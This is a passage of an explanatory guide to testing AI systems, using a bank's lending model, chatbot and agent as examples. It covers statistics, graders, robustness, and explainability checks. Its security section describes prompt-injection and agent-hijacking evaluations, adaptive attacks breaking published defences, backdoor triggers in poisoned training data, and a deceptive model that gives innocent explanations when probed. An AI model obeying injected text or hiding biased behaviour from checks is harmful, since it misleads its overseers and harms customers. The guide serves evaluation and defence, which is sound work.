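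An average over several runs still doesn't show how consistent an agent is. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. A programmer who can check the results and try again may care about the 52.9%. A bank customer gets one attempt, so the 34.4% is more relevant, while a bank whose agent handles the same kind of request every day should want to know the 15.5%. The best agent in the study had a narrower range, from 49.1% all five times to 76.2% at least once. Today's strongest agents may be steadier, but a tester has to run them repeatedly to find out.

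Repeated runs can't replace new questions, however. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the tester chose. On those assumptions, five answers to each of 200 questions give about as precise a score as one answer to each of 430. A tester who counted them as 1,000 independent cases would report far too narrow an interval.

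NIST's report also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. With enough repeats, a tester can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like. But the bank's future customers won't ask the same 1,000 questions, so the bank needs generalised accuracy, which has wider intervals. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It also tried a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data.

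It is easier to tell which of two models is better if both answer the same questions. Suppose the bank's old chatbot scored 90% and the new one 92%, each on 1,000 questions. If the tester treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, the difference is 2 points with a margin of 2.5 points, so it could easily be luck. But if the chatbots differed on only 60 questions, with the new one right on 40 and the old one right on 20, the margin falls to about 1.5 points and the improvement is probably real. Small differences between agents take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

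### How a good score can mislead

A confidence interval covers only the random error from sampling the test cases. A score can have a narrow interval and still be wrong for other reasons, and collecting more cases of the same kind won't correct those errors.

Test questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, probably leaked into models' training data, a problem called **contamination**. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse when researchers wrote new problems of the same kind. Tabular models can have a similar problem. The bank's data might include the date a loan went to debt collectors, which staff fill in only after a default. A model trained and tested with that column would seem very accurate in testing but do poorly on new applicants.

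The best defence is to keep the test cases secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a NIST programme that began in 2026 tests models on data they can't have seen. The people adjusting the system must not see the test cases either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the EU, describes tuning prompts on the same items used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final test. For a bank with 1,000 questions, that leaves 200 to 300, which is too few for a score of 92% to show that the system meets a 90% target. The guide says the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the bank should work out how many final cases it needs before it divides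 up the questions.

A test score can mislead when the test cases don't represent the ones the model will face. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took all their items from easily available data, and another 27.0% took some of them from it. They give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, whose writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on that exam doesn't predict how a model will handle harder numbers. The bank's past loans are also unrepresentative, because they leave out everyone it rejected.

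**Errors by an AI grader.** Grading thousands of chatbot answers by hand is expensive, so testers often use another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the grader's mistakes bias the score. A grader might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a chatbot is right 92% of the time, this grader will pass 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.3, or 85.2%, of its answers, and the chatbot will miss its 90% target. A chatbot that is right half the time will score 60%, and a perfect one will score 90%. The grader therefore overstates the accuracy of weak chatbots and understates that of strong ones.

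The tester can undo this by having people grade a sample as well and using it to estimate the grader's two error rates. If *g* is the share of answers the grader passed, *a* the share of correct answers it accepts and *r* the share of incorrect answers it rejects, the corrected accuracy is

(*g* + *r* − 1)/(*a* + *r* − 1).

Here that is (0.852 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which gives back 92%. But the correction adds uncertainty. If people graded 200 random answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 7 points, even if the AI grader marked a million more. The 200 human grades alone give a margin of less than 4 points, so the bank would do better without this grader. A grader that was right 98% of the time on both kinds of answer would cut the margin to about 2 points and be worth using.

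A tester also cannot assume that a grader makes the same errors on every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A bank might call a multiple-choice finance exam a test of "financial advice", but a chatbot could pass it and still be very bad at working out what a worried customer is asking. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity, and only 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also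 left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a major conference. The weaknesses are too common for these limitations to change the overall conclusion much.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a check from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give similar results across models (convergent validity) and should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The bank could give five chatbots its finance exam and have staff grade the same five on real conversations. If the two rankings had little in common, the exam would be measuring something other than good advice.

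### The minimum to report

Official guidance on all this is recent. NIST's 2025 report on ARIA, a pilot evaluation, listed capturing measurement uncertainty among the work that NIST still had to do. In January 2026 it issued a draft on language-model benchmarks, AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as covering the choice of objectives and benchmarks, the running of tests, and the analysis and reporting of results. The international guide builds on that draft, but leaves open which practices a tester with little money should put first. Confidence intervals are a good place to start because they need no extra testing. For accuracy, a suite should report at least:

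- the exact version and settings of the model, and what the test is meant to measure
- where the cases came from, how the tester chose them, and whether the model or its developers could have seen them
- the number of cases, clusters and runs, and the number of positive cases for a classifier
- a metric that suits the model: precision and recall, word error rate, correct answers or completed tasks
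- a 95% interval that allows for clustering, next to a threshold set before the test, with "inconclusive" as a possible verdict
- for chatbots and agents, the share of cases they got right on every run
- calibration by band, wherever someone will act on the model's confidence
- separate results, with intervals, for types of case chosen in advance
- who or what graded the answers, and an AI grader's error rates against human grades
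- the evidence that a good score predicts good performance in actual use

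## Robustness and security: changed inputs and deliberate attacks

Robustness tests measure a model's average result over changes that are likely to occur without anyone meaning harm, such as a customer sending a blurred photograph of a payslip. Security tests cover changes that somebody chooses because they make the model fail, and the tester looks for the worst result an attacker could cause.

Suppose *f* is the model, *x* is an input with the right answer *y*, and *t* is a change to the input. Let [*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *y*] equal 1 if the model still gives the right answer after the change, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

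- robustness is the average of [*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *y*] over the test inputs and over the changes *t* in a stated set *T*
- security is the average, over the test inputs, of the lowest value of [*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *y*] for any change *t* in the attacker's budget *B*, the set of changes that the attacker can afford to make.

Robustness and security can be very different for the same model. Suppose a tester makes ten altered versions of each of 1,000 payslips, and the bank's image model misreads 500 of the 10,000 versions. Its robustness is 95%. If the errors are all ten versions of the same 50 payslips, an attacker who can choose the version will succeed with only those 50, so security is also 95%. But if the errors are one version each of 500 different payslips, the attacker will succeed with half of the payslips, and security is 50%. Real attackers have far more than ten versions to choose from,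 so even 50% is probably too high.

People use "robustness" and "security" inconsistently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, notes that the ability to withstand attacks is often called "robustness". A buyer who sees a "robustness score" should therefore ask whether it is an average or a worst case.

### Changes without an attacker

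Average accuracy depends on which changes the tester includes and how much weight each one gets. Suppose the payslip reader is right on 98% of clear photographs, 90% of tilted ones and 60% of blurred ones. With equal weights, the average is about 83%. If 80% of customers' photographs are clear, 15% are tilted and 5% are blurred, it is about 95%. The bank should take its weights from a sample of real photographs and also report the three figures separately, because a customer whose camera takes blurred photographs will get only 60% accuracy.

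A test should also vary the strength of each change. A tester can blur the same photographs a little, then more, and plot accuracy at each step. The bank can then ask the customer for another picture when the blur reaches the level where accuracy collapses. Speech testers do the same with the ratio of speech to noise. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels their power is equal. Adding traffic noise to clean recordings is easy, but people talk differently next to a road, so the test should also include some real noisy calls.

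Tabular models often receive data with missing values. The simplest test deletes values at random and measures how far accuracy falls, but this is too easy if people leave boxes empty for a reason. Suppose the bank's software replaces a missing income with the average, £35,000. When the tester deletes incomes at random, the replacement is too high for some applicants and too low for others. But if the applicants who leave the box empty mostly have very low incomes, £35,000 is too high for nearly all of them, and the model will approve loans that they can't repay. The tester should therefore copy the pattern of gaps in real applications.

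A tester can word each question for a chatbot in several ways and count how many questions the chatbot answers correctly in every wording. The wordings of one question form a cluster and don't count as independent cases. As in any metamorphic test, somebody also has to check that the change doesn't alter the correct answer, since "Can I repay early?" and "Do I have to repay early?" look similar but need different answers.

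For an agent, the changes happen in the software around it. A tool might time out, or a button might move on a web page. If the change makes the task impossible, the agent should stop and say so. The tester should therefore report both how often the agent finished the tasks that were still possible and how often it left the records in a correct state.

A model can also fail on clean inputs because they come from a different population. The lending model described earlier was wrong for 30% of applicants under 25 and about 4.4% of everyone else, or 7% overall. If the bank advertised to students and the share of young applicants rose from 10% to 40%, the error rate would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 4.4%, or about 15%, with no change to the model. The error rate would exceed the bank's 8% limit once under-25s made up about 14% of applicants. A suite can run this calculation for any mix of customers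 the bank expects.

The calculation assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. A recession could change who repays in every group, and reweighting data from good years wouldn't reveal that. If the bank has records from the last recession, it can train a copy of the model without them and then test the copy on them. It can do the same with a region or a branch. This gives some idea of how the model would cope with conditions it hasn't seen, though the next recession may be different from the last. (Checking for such changes once the model is in use is a matter for monitoring.)

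### What a formal guarantee proves

All these tests cover a finite number of changes. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the model's output stays the same for every change in a stated region, including untested ones.

Formal verification can provide such a proof by analysing the model's arithmetic directly. It could show, for example, that the lending model gives one particular applicant the same decision at any income between £29,900 and £30,100 if everything else stays fixed. Vassilev and colleagues write that these methods take a lot of computation, scale badly to large networks and handle only certain kinds of arithmetic. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, describes a similar problem with ordinary software, most of which goes unverified because verifying a program is often a bigger job than writing it.

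Randomised smoothing works on larger models. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability of at least *p* on each noisy copy, where *p* is more than a half. Then the winner can't change for any input within a distance

*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

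of the original. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. The tester estimates *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee itself has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

The region is usually tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and *p* is 99%, then *r* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. Raising each of them by 0.05, which makes the picture slightly brighter, moves it a distance of 0.05 × √150,000, or about 19. This is more than 30 times the guaranteed distance, so the guarantee wouldn't cover even a mild brightness test. But it covers every possible pattern of tampering within 0.58, which no amount of ordinary testing could do.

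A guarantee proves that the model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model could misread a payslip and give the same wrong answer for every altered version the guarantee covers. The useful figure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model is right and the guarantee reaches a stated distance. Vassilev and colleagues note that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test cases and tends to reduce ordinary accuracy.

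Guarantees of this kind are hard to apply to chatbots because the size of a change to a text is a poor guide to how much its meaning changes. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence may preserve it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in modern cryptography. People adopt most defences because they seem to work, so testers have to attack them to find out whether they do.

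### Threat models and four kinds of attack

A worst-case test has to limit the attacker, because an attacker who could do anything could just replace the model. Testers set this limit with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Galinkin borrows the idea from information security and compares it to securing a house by checking the locks, windows and entrances.

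Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to disrupt the service, make the model give wrong outputs or extract private information. With generative AI, an attacker may also want help with something harmful. Some attackers may be able to change the training data, its labels, the source code, the model itself or the inputs, while others may only be able to send queries. Their knowledge ranges from everything about the model (white-box) to almost nothing (black-box), with grey-box attackers in between. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, so the bank still has to set its own thresholds.

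| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the finished model gives a wrong output | Control of some inputs | Success rate, with the size of the change and the number of queries |
| Data poisoning | Adds or alters training data so that the model learns something false | Control of some training data | Errors caused, with the share of the data altered |
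| Model theft | Builds a copy of the model from its answers | The ability to send queries | Agreement between copy and original, with the number of queries |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads | The ability to write something the model will read | Share of attempts in which the model obeys |

**Evasion** works on many types of model. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, and an almost imperceptibly altered sound recording that a speech model transcribed as whatever the attacker wanted. Researchers usually limit the attacker to changes that people wouldn't notice. That limit suits photographs but not loan applications, where an applicant can invent a job, however noticeable the change, but can't edit the credit bureau's file. The bank should list the fields an applicant can falsify and the lies its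 checks would catch, then search for the smallest remaining lie that turns a rejection into an approval. The model may be working properly when such a lie succeeds, since a higher income ought to raise the score. The weakness is then in the wider system, which accepted false information.

Real attackers often use crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 designed to evade it, mostly through simple changes such as cropping and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. A suite that runs only sophisticated attacks could miss a system's weakness to simple ones.

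**Data poisoning** is easiest to notice when it damages the whole model, because ordinary accuracy falls. Targeted poisoning changes the answer in only a few chosen cases. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so the model can still score well on normal test data. Vassilev and colleagues list real cases of poisoning involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter and a service that identifies malicious software. All three kept learning from new data after release, so outsiders could supply some of it. A bank that regularly retrains its lending model on its own customers' data faces a similar risk.

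**Model theft** requires only a copy that behaves much like the original. Vassilev and colleagues say an exact copy is impossible to extract. An approximate copy can still save a competitor the cost of training, and other attackers can use it to develop attacks that work on the original. The tester has to measure agreement between the two models carefully. If the lending model approves 90% of applicants, a "copy" that approves everyone will agree with it 90% of the time, even though it can't distinguish between applicants.

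**Prompt injection** works because an agent usually receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text. A customer might upload a letter containing a sentence addressed to the bank's agent, and the agent might obey it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for this. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules. In the standard threat model, the user is honest and someone else wrote the hostile text. The bank should also test the case where the customer is the attacker.

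Attacks that reveal training data are the subject of the section on privacy.

### Why counting failures isn't enough

Suppose a tester sends the chatbot 300 randomly chosen messages and it handles all of them safely. If its failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 safe responses would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such messages is below about 1%. In general, if *n* random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

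The result holds only if future messages come from the same random source, and an attacker's messages don't. Suppose one in ten million possible messages would make the chatbot reveal another customer's file. The chance that 300 random messages include one of them is 0.003%. But an attacker who finds such a message can send it repeatedly and succeed every time. The tester's 1% limit doesn't measure how hard such a message is to find.

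Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by persisting. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. So a bank that might accept a model misreading 1% of payslips shouldn't accept the same failure rate when attackers try to make the model give away a customer's file.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many security tests use a fixed attack, such as a published list of hostile messages. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on how the system responds. The difference has mattered for years in image recognition, where Vassilev and colleagues describe a long series of defences that withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. In one study, researchers got past 13 published defences by designing attacks for each.

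Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' creators had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Adaptive attacks, some automated and some by people, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence. A bank also needs to know how much an attack would cost, which they did not set out to measure.

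CAISI found a similar gap in January 2025 using AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does ordinary tasks and comes across hostile text. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks and keeping others for the final test. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is now very old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Keeping some tasks back is still worth copying, because it shows whether an attack works on tasks its designers didn't practise on.

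CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when counting cases where at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. The goals of the five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, since an average gives a harmless email the same weight as a theft.

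Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated the comparison for ten defences and five main target models. Their attacker was a language model that saw only whether each attempt had worked, and it had six rounds in which to improve. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
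|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Mainly restricts what the agent can do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A tester using only the fixed attack would have ranked PIGuard first of these four defences, but it came third against the adaptive attack. The results also depended on the model. The adaptive attack beat PIGuard far less often on Gemini 2.5 Flash (4.6% of the time) than on GPT-4o-mini, but it beat DRIFT more often (9.0%). On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack almost never worked even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to work against it.

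Defences can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share that agents completed by between a quarter and a half. A suite should always report task completion next to attack success, because an agent could avoid every hijacking by refusing to do anything.

The attack's success also depended heavily on how specific the user's instructions were. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document said. "Change my address to 12 Mill Road" is a much safer request than "deal with everything in this email". If the bank's staff will make open-ended requests like the latter, the test has to include them.

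Two smaller findings from 2026 fit the general pattern but need some caution. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks rarely succeeded against some defences, while adaptive attacks on the same defences succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups that were meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

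That filter runs outside the model, so no message can make it ignore its rules. This is a better reason to trust it than the 15,000 attacks, because another attacker might try something different. The filter can still miss a secret it doesn't recognise, and a filter on replies wouldn't stop an agent from moving money. Ma and colleagues make a similar argument for two defences that track where information came from and prevent untrusted text from triggering important actions. The attacker's wording doesn't matter as long as the restrictions are correct, so a tester should check the restrictions as well as attack the system.

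A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness on its own. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, describes an automated attack that never succeeded and so got no signal for improving. The paper does not count this as evidence that the defence can withstand adaptive attacks, and more researchers should do the same. A suite should report how hard the attackers tried, for example "no successful attack in 40 hours by two experienced testers with black-box access", and should not use the word "secure".

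### Comparing models when the attacks change

Adaptive attacks make systems hard to compare. If one tester breaks the bank's agent and another fails to break a competitor's, the competitor's agent may be more secure, or the second tester may be less skilled. Giving every tester the same number of attempts helps, but it doesn't remove differences in skill.

Public competitions are one solution, because many people attack the same models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, so a pass mark of zero failures would not have helped a buyer choose between them. Their failure rates differed sharply, though, and the more capable models weren't always safer. The full paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents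 to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), explains that the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that people wouldn't all attack the same famous model. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models to make the comparison fairer, so the results may not apply to the way customers use them.

CAISI also reports that attacks that beat the most secure models tended to work on less secure ones, while the reverse was much less likely. This suggests that a practical fixed test could consist of attacks that have beaten the most secure models, run on all the others. The collection will go out of date and needs regular additions. The competition has become a series, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026.

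Fixed attacks are still useful because they are cheap to run, are the same for every model, and show whether an old weakness has come back after retraining. A bank could run them on every new version of its chatbot and pay for an adaptive attack before each major release. Failing the fixed attacks is good evidence that a system is insecure, but a system that passes still needs to be tested with adaptive ones.

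### What a black-box suite can't test

A tester with black-box access can run many evasion attacks. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. The tester can also develop an attack on a similar model and try it on the real one. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which small change does the most damage, so the attack is generally stronger. A suite should run both kinds of attack where it can, because some defences disrupt that calculation without making the model any harder to fool. In *AI-Compass*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared seven earlier testing tools and listed two that covered white-box attacks and none that covered black-box ones. They left out well-known attack libraries that they discuss elsewhere, so the software existed, but a tester would have had to combine several tools.

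Black-box access suits tests of model theft, since a thief has the same access. It also suits tests of prompt injection, if the tester can put text where the agent will read it and see what the agent does afterwards. The injection tests require a copy of the bank's system with invented customers, because a successful attack on the real system could empty a customer's account.

Poisoning is the biggest gap. A black-box tester can't inspect the training data, and will find a backdoor only by happening to use its trigger. Even a patch of three by three pixels can have about 10⁶⁵ different colour patterns, which is too many to try. White-box tools can search a model's weights for triggers, but Vassilev and colleagues say these tools generally assume a fixed pattern and may miss subtler ones. To find out how vulnerable the training process is, a tester has to poison a copy of the data, retrain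 the model and measure the damage, which normally only the developer can do. Formal verification also requires the model's weights.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025), from a community known for its widely used software security guidance, is a useful checklist for finding such gaps. It lists 32 tests across four layers of an AI system: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. An outsider could run the tests for prompt injection and model extraction through the application, but the tests for poisoned training sets, tampering by suppliers and theft of the model during development need access to data, code or servers. The guide mainly covers attacks and harmful outputs. Only one of the 32 titles, "robustness to new data", is clearly about inputs that change without an attacker, so a bank would have to add its own tests for blurred photographs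 and empty boxes.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* puts understanding the system and identifying threats before designing any attacks. A bank that instead starts with a ready-made list of attacks may spend its whole budget on jailbreaks and never consider who can add records to its training data.

When a suite can't run a test, its report should list the test as "not tested" and state what access it would need. The bank may never get that access for its rented chatbot, but it can limit the damage that a poisoned model could do. For example, it could deny the agent permission to send money or to open more than one customer's file at a time. It can then test those limits without that access, by replacing the model with a program that deliberately attempts forbidden actions and checking that the rest of the system blocks every one.

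## Explainability: whether an explanation is true and usable

An explanation of a loan decision may be false, if the model's output depended on other factors, or it may be true but too complicated to use. A test suite has to check for both problems, because fixing one doesn't fix the other.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency is the broadest of these terms. Levene and colleagues use it for disclosure about the whole system, including its data. The bank is transparent if it publishes an honest description of its lending system. A tester can check that the description covers the required points and matches the system in use.

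A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output, such as a table that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Because the table is the model itself, it explains the model accurately. However, Galinkin notes that people struggle to follow even linear models when they have many inputs, although these models only multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

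A more complicated model has to be explained after the fact, usually by a separate program that studies the model's behaviour, and the explanation can be wrong. Galinkin cites research in which explanations made people more confident in a model's predictions even when the explanations were incorrect. So if the bank asks customers whether its rejection letters are convincing, a high score won't show whether the letters are true.

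### How SHAP and LIME divide up a decision

SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a decision. SHAP uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

For example, the lending model might give applicants a 90% chance of repayment on average, but give 60% to someone with a low income and two missed payments. SHAP has to divide the 30-point drop between the two inputs. With only this applicant's income filled in, and the missed payments taken from other people's applications, the average prediction is 85%. With only the missed payments filled in, it is 80%. If SHAP adds the income first, the income accounts for 5 points and the missed payments for the other 25. In the opposite order, the missed payments account for 10 points and the income for 20. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 12.5 points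 to income and 17.5 to missed payments. In general, the contribution of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = the average, over all orders, of *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*),

where *S* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in the order, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only those inputs have the applicant's own values. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible sets, so software often estimates the average from a sample.

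A SHAP value depends on whose applications supply the missing values. An income of £25,000 will probably lower an applicant's score when the comparison group is applicants who earn £35,000, and raise it when the group is students who earn £12,000. Galinkin mentions critics who object to this kind of inconsistency. A suite that reports SHAP values should name the comparison group.

LIME explains a model's output for one case by making many slightly altered copies of the case, running the model on each, and fitting a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. This works only if a linear formula fits well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula no better than always predicting the average. On five datasets, the fit got much worse as the neural networks gained layers. The paper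 promotes a replacement for LIME, which is a reason to look for this weakness, but a test suite can easily check the fit by printing R² next to each explanation.

SHAP and LIME can disagree about the same decision even when both calculations are right. Take an applicant who earns £200,000. SHAP may rank income as the main reason for approval, because most people earn far less. LIME may give income a weight near zero, because the model would treat £195,000 and £205,000 the same. The bank should choose the method that suits the question before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever reasons look better. A suite can run both and report how often their top three inputs overlap, but agreement doesn't prove either is right.

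### Surrogates, and trees too large to read

A surrogate is a simple model that a tester trains to imitate a complicated one. The tester runs the lending model on thousands of applications and trains a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict its decisions. IBM's AITEST is one tool that builds such trees. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate *g* agrees with the model *f*:

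fidelity = (number of cases where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of cases tested).

The usual measure of a decision tree's simplicity is its depth, the largest number of checks it can apply to one case. Levene and colleagues describe depth as a stand-in for how well people will understand the tree.

The two goals conflict even for a very simple model. Imagine one that rejects anyone with at least five of nine warning signs, such as a missed payment or a recent change of job. To keep the arithmetic easy, each sign appears in half of all applications, independently of the others. These are the best trees of each depth:

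| Depth | Endings in the flow chart | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 6 | 71% |
| 5 | 20 | 79% |
| 7 | 70 | 86% |
| 9 | 252 | 100% |

The tree with six endings fits on a card but is wrong about 29% of applicants. The smallest tree that matches the model exactly would fill several pages. Real warning signs tend to occur together, so small trees would do better in practice.

A suite should report the number of endings as well as the depth, because a tree only nine questions deep can have 252 endings. A regulator couldn't take in all of them, but a rejected applicant has to follow only one path of at most nine questions. The rule "reject anyone with five of the nine signs" also explains the whole model in one line, so a huge tree may mean only that a tree is the wrong format.

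Many lending models combine hundreds of decision trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any such model into the smallest single tree that always gives the same answers. They also proved that even checking whether a given tree matches the model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Testers therefore usually estimate fidelity from a sample, with a confidence interval like the one for accuracy.

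High overall fidelity can hide failures among the people who most need an explanation. Suppose the bank's model rejects 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and a tree's predictions differ from the model's for 500 applicants, for a fidelity of 95%. If the model rejected 400 of those 500, the tree matches it for only 60% of rejected applicants. *ReasonX* (2026) calculates fidelity separately for each path through the tree, so the bank could tell an applicant's loan officer how reliable that path is.

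Buyers should also check what a fidelity score means. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average error, so lower is better, which it describes as "somewhat paradoxical". It also measures instability by applying the explanation for one case to that case's nearest neighbours. High instability is a useful warning, although explanations should differ between neighbours if the model treats them differently.

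A surrogate can also match the model closely but lose the accuracy that makes the model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained surrogates to copy neural networks that predict numbers. Some had high fidelity but predicted the real outcomes worse than a simple linear model trained directly on the data. A suite should also test the surrogate's accuracy on past loans. If the surrogate is as accurate as the original model, the bank should consider using it to make the decisions, which would then need no separate explanation.

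### Checking an explanation against the model

A **deletion test** removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Suppose the explanation of a 60% score lists three inputs, and the tester replaces them with typical values. If the score rises to 82%, but only to 64% when three random inputs are replaced instead, the result supports the explanation. The random comparison is essential for images, because a black square over part of a payslip could change the output wherever it was placed. Deletion can also miss duplicated information. If an application includes income figures from both the applicant and the employer, removing either one may change nothing, so the tester should remove related inputs together.

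In a **randomised-model check**, the tester replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. This removes everything the payslip reader learned in training. If the method still highlights the same printed figures, it is responding to the image and not to that learning. This check needs white-box access, and passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

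A tester can also train a model to reject people solely because of their postcode, then check whether the explanation method identifies the postcode as the reason. This works well for catching honest mistakes but less well against a dishonest developer. Galinkin describes research in which such methods gave innocent explanations for a deliberately deceptive, biased model. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial applications, so a developer can build a model that applies a harmless rule to any application that looks artificial. An independent tester should therefore also change one input at a time in realistic applications and check whether the decision changes.

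The easiest explanation to check is a counterfactual, which states what would have led to a different result. If a loan rejection letter says "you would have qualified with one missed payment instead of two", the tester can change that entry and run the model again. Galinkin wrote in 2022 that counterfactual explanations were not yet developed enough to use. That seems too pessimistic for a lending model, where the tester can check the statement with one query. It is harder to ensure that an explanation is useful, since "you would have qualified if you were ten years older" may also be true but gives the applicant nothing to act on. The tester needs a list of things that applicants can change, and the bank needs to say how long the advice will hold, because retraining the model may make it false.

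### Testing explanations on people

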